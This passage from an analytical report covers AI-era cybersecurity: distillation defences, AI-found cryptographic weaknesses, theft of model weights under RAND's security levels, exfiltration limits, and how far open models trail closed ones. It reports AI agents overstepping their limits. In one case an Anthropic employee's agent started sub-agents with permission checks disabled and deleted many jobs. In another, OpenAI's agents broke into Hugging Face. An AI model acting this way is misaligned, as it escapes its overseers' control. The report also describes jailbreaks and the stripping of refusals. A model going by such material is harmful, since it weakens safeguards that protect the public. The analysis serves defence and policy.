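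Anthropic calls this early evidence, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Even a real reduction of 90% to 99% might not be enough. It would cut 190 million exchanges to between 1.9 million and 19 million, and the upper figure is more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Bans and classifiers cannot take back exchanges that a lab already holds, or that it bought from somebody else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

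Regional restrictions have not kept the labs out either. All seven labs are Chinese, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The restrictions do raise the labs' costs and give Anthropic a reason to demand identification from a suspicious account. But they also shut out Chinese users who only want to write software or protect a network.

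### What the defences cost honest users

Anthropic says its new classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that customers may have to pay for blocked requests.

Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning affects every user. Someone checking a surprising answer can no longer follow all the steps that led to it, and researchers who study how models reason lose some of their evidence. Fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so Anthropic has also tightened its checks on these routes, and students and small research groups now have to provide more proof that they are legitimate.

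Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard has acted. Fable 5's response to suspected distillation was visible from the start. But Anthropic launched the model with a separate, invisible safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models.

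After criticism, Anthropic apologised within days and made the safeguard visible. It explained, in words Willison also quoted, that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic had chosen the invisible version to release the model sooner, a decision it called "the wrong tradeoff".

In September, by contrast, the American agencies advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the collected data less valuable. This could work well against a lab that doesn't notice. But a customer wrongly flagged as a copier would also get worse answers without knowing it, and in security work a subtly wrong answer could leave a flaw unrepaired.

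### Answers that are dangerous by themselves

An attacker can use a report of an unrepaired flaw without access to the model that found it. Defences against distillation do not prevent this, because the attacker needs only one document. Jailbreak classifiers do not prevent it either, because a vetted user may have generated the report while doing approved work.

Security researchers handle such findings through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes. The delay protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw and the report does not leak. The deadline pressures makers who would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

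AI strains this arrangement by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has said that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. As a hypothetical example, if testers found 1,000 flaws a month and software makers repaired 600, there would be 2,400 unrepaired flaws after six months. The finder and the software's maker would know about each flaw, and it might also be recorded in a stored conversation with the model. Someone who stole this backlog would have much of what a restricted model could provide, without having to search for the flaws.

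### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic method is harder to fix than a flaw in one program, because no single company can issue a repair and everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

Anthropic had published such findings before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them in July informed designers while giving attackers little help. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and can test the candidate methods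 before relying on them.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and asked for its views on how much to make public, and how soon.

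Anthropic and OpenAI now limit who can see their models' findings about encryption flaws, and are withholding their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, rather than several years from now.

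Secrecy on this scale makes the danger hard for outsiders to judge. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weakness is serious but difficult to exploit. Independent cryptographers cannot check whether this is the case, and organisations do not know which systems to replace first.

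Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, but she wants organisations to speed up their post-quantum preparation.

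The companies' own account supports her. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could do the same, and the companies acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. Competitors also learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

Withholding the methods is still sensible, because publishing them would help attackers at once, while replacing the affected systems takes months or years. But withholding them only delays attackers, perhaps not for long. If open models are as close behind in mathematics as the AI Security Institute found them to be on cyber tasks, other groups could have models that can find these weaknesses by the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own systems. Most organisations will probably take longer.

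## Theft of model weights and the role of open models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans, because these run on the developer's servers. The stolen model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that anyone who has the weights can often reverse those refusals easily by training the model further. The developer also cannot withdraw a stolen copy the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

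Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which describes how its parts fit together and is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute allows for each simulated intrusion would cost less than $500. Newer models may cost more to run, but the thief still avoids the training cost.

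Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so anyone who steals one model has both. Sharing weights also makes the restricted version harder to protect. A model offered only to a few dozen partners can run on a small number of closely guarded machines, but a model on general sale needs copies of its weights on many more.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave developers and governments a common vocabulary for discussing weight theft. Based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

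| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
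| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, both defend against states, but SL5 assumes that the state wants the weights more. RAND assumes that leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A state could plausibly decide that a model able to break into hardened systems justifies one of those few operations.

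RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

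They did agree that insiders are a major risk. RAND also warns that strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another, since a well-guarded data centre is little help if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

A competitor can also gain a lot by learning the techniques a developer uses to improve its AI systems, even without taking any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to these techniques, some of which a person could reveal in a short conversation. They would help a rival laboratory build its own model, but would be of little use to a criminal who wants a working model now.

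### What the developers say they can withstand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable measures for protecting weights. A second employee must approve each request for access. Staff devices run only approved software, and privileged users of its cloud systems must log in again every hour. Even if a thief steals valid login details, Anthropic's systems should reject any sensitive operation from outside approved networks. The company also separates its networks, looks for unusual activity, and limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas.

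Anthropic says it designed these measures to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop states that target it specifically, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which would include an ordinary engineer whose job involves those systems, regardless of skill. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover disgruntled employees, so Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of SL3 on insiders.

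Anthropic's August risk report still treated state attackers as out of scope, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that no leading AI developer can currently stop them. It also expects the problem to get harder, partly because stricter identity checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get the capability through the service, which gives adversaries more reason to steal the weights. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that weight security now matters too much for Anthropic to leave states out. The objection is fair as a judgement of the risk, although admitting the gap is more useful to outsiders than promising protection that Anthropic can't provide.

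Outsiders cannot easily check even the narrower claim, because Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten measures from the public version of the August report. An earlier critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams covers any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The promise is harder to keep because all three sell access to Claude models through their own cloud services.

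OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), restricts who can use them, and isolates Astra more strictly than earlier models. It tightened its internal controls on training and testing after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI does not say which class of attacker these measures should stop, so its account is harder to judge than Anthropic's.

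News reports in December gave a rough outside assessment of security at both companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both were at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays the same report but puts both below that level. A company below level 3 would be less able to resist a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee. On either account, neither company could reliably stop a capable state.

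AI agents have made insider risk harder to manage, because an agent can hold some of the same permissions as the employee who started it. The August blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The company was not monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic noticed. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring records to confirm this. The post does not say that anyone copied weights, but an agent that only copied files would have left no deletions to alert Anthropic. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover all staff or all work on such machines.

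### How a limit on outgoing data slows a theft

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the time needed to steal them depends on how fast data can leave the network where they are stored. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of the protections it announced in May 2025.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up two terabytes. The limits below are also invented.

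| Assumed limit on outgoing data | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |

A slower copy gives the security team longer to notice it. If the team has an independent 5% chance of noticing the transfer each day, it has about an 11% chance of catching a thief who needs 2.3 days and a 69% chance of catching one who needs 23. The limit therefore works best with good monitoring, because if nobody is watching, even the thief with the slowest connection gets the whole file in 23 days.

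RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely disruptive. Whether a limit can stop theft without disrupting normal work depends partly on where the company applies it. Suppose a server answers 100 customers at once, sending each one 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. That is only 20 kilobytes a second, so the server would take more than three years to send two terabytes. A thousand such servers would together send that much legitimate traffic in about 28 hours. A limit on each machine can therefore be much tighter than a limit on the company's total traffic.

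Real services also send images and files, which require a higher limit, and staff sometimes have to move entire copies of the weights to new data centres. Each exception to the limit needs its own protection. RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware, because an attacker who controls a system may be able to change a limit set in software.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

As of early December 2026, no theft of a restricted model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The December reports described weak security but no break-in. In the April incident involving Mythos Preview, contractors obtained a key that let them use the model for roughly two weeks but did not reach its weights. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

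RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second, citing reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It judges leading AI companies to be at roughly SL3.

The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has put a stolen model up for sale, since buyers and researchers would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole Mythos 5 would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

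### What open models can already do

How much a thief would gain from stealing a restricted model's weights depends on how much more capable that model is than the best open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anybody can legally download them and run the models privately, without the safeguards that depend on the developer's servers.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their external safeguards off. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the tests.

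| Test | GLM-5.2, an earlier open model | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step simulated intrusion | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws for which the model built an exploit that ran the attacker's code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But the result shows that an open model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it access.

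The gap is much clearer on the exploit test, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall by earning credit for earlier stages, such as making the browser crash, but it never reached the final stage, in which the attacker's code runs on the target. Allowing for chance, its true rate of reaching that stage on similar tasks is unlikely to be above about 7%, compared with nearly 50% for the leading models.

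This helps explain the argument that restricting Mythos achieved little. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers, partly because of work by AISLE, an AI security company, thought smaller open models could already do much of what Mythos did. In May, Schneier linked to an AISLE analysis as evidence that a smaller, cheaper model could match Mythos with more help from its user.

Schneier was writing about finding vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3's results concern exploiting them and carrying out an intrusion without help. Open models could therefore be close to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities but far behind it at the other two tasks. Smaller models also need extra help from someone who knows where to look. A skilled attacker may lose little by using a smaller model, but an unskilled attacker would lose the main benefit of Mythos, which is that it can do much of an expert's work.

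GPT-5.5, Schneier's other example, differs from an open model as a baseline because the public cannot switch off its safeguards. Its availability is a good argument that Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview behind similar safeguards, as it later sold Fable 5. It is a weaker argument for removing the safeguards, because the institutes measured what such models can do without them. However, the AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so the safeguards offered less protection against experts than against everybody else.

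Open models have also improved since the Kimi K3 test. The August blog post offers the opinion that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. Zhipu's own figures support this for reproducing known flaws, but its model was still well behind at building exploits.

### What a delay of months is worth

The usual reply to Schneier's argument is that a temporary restriction can still be useful. If open models reach the same ability several months later, defenders with early access can use those months to find and repair flaws. AISI describes this gap as preparation time.

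The institute's estimate of four to seven months comes from comparing open models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated intrusions it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

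The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so defenders seem to be getting less time. But the institute cautions that the new figure does not predict how quickly open models will match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's results suggest that the speed of catching up differs between tasks. It did slightly better on average in simulated intrusions than Opus 4.6, a model five months older, but had not begun to catch up at producing finished exploits.

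If open models catch up with a restricted model a few months sooner, attackers could have many more unrepaired flaws to use. In an invented example, a restricted model lets defenders find 10,000 flaws at once, and software makers repair 1,500 a month. If an open model can find the same flaws after four months, 4,000 will still be unrepaired, but if it takes seven months, none will be. Faster repairs would be as valuable as a longer delay.

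Repairing a flaw does not protect anyone who fails to install the update. RAND cites SamSam, a ransomware operation that between 2015 and 2018 attacked systems through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. The break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in an employee's home media software, which the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A delay of four to seven months will change little for organisations that update this slowly. It will help browsers, phones and large cloud services most, because they can update quickly, but these are also the hardened targets that open models still struggle to exploit.

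Restriction therefore already does little to protect small, badly defended networks. Attackers don't need the best model for those, and open models are cheap to run. The institute estimates that an attempt at its simulated intrusion cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The cheaper models didn't get as far, but a criminal with many possible victims can tolerate a high failure rate. Better security, such as the active defenders and alarms that the simulation lacked, would help these networks more than keeping Mythos 5 from the public.

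The delay is worthwhile for hardened targets as long as defenders use it and nobody steals the weights in the meantime. A theft would give one attacker the restricted model's full ability while software makers were still making repairs, and the software makers would not know they had less time than they thought. The attackers most likely to succeed are the states that Anthropic says it cannot stop, and they are also among those most interested in hardened targets. A stolen copy would lose its advantage as open models caught up, but on current estimates that would take months. Astra needed less than two days to produce a working exploit for a fully protected browser.
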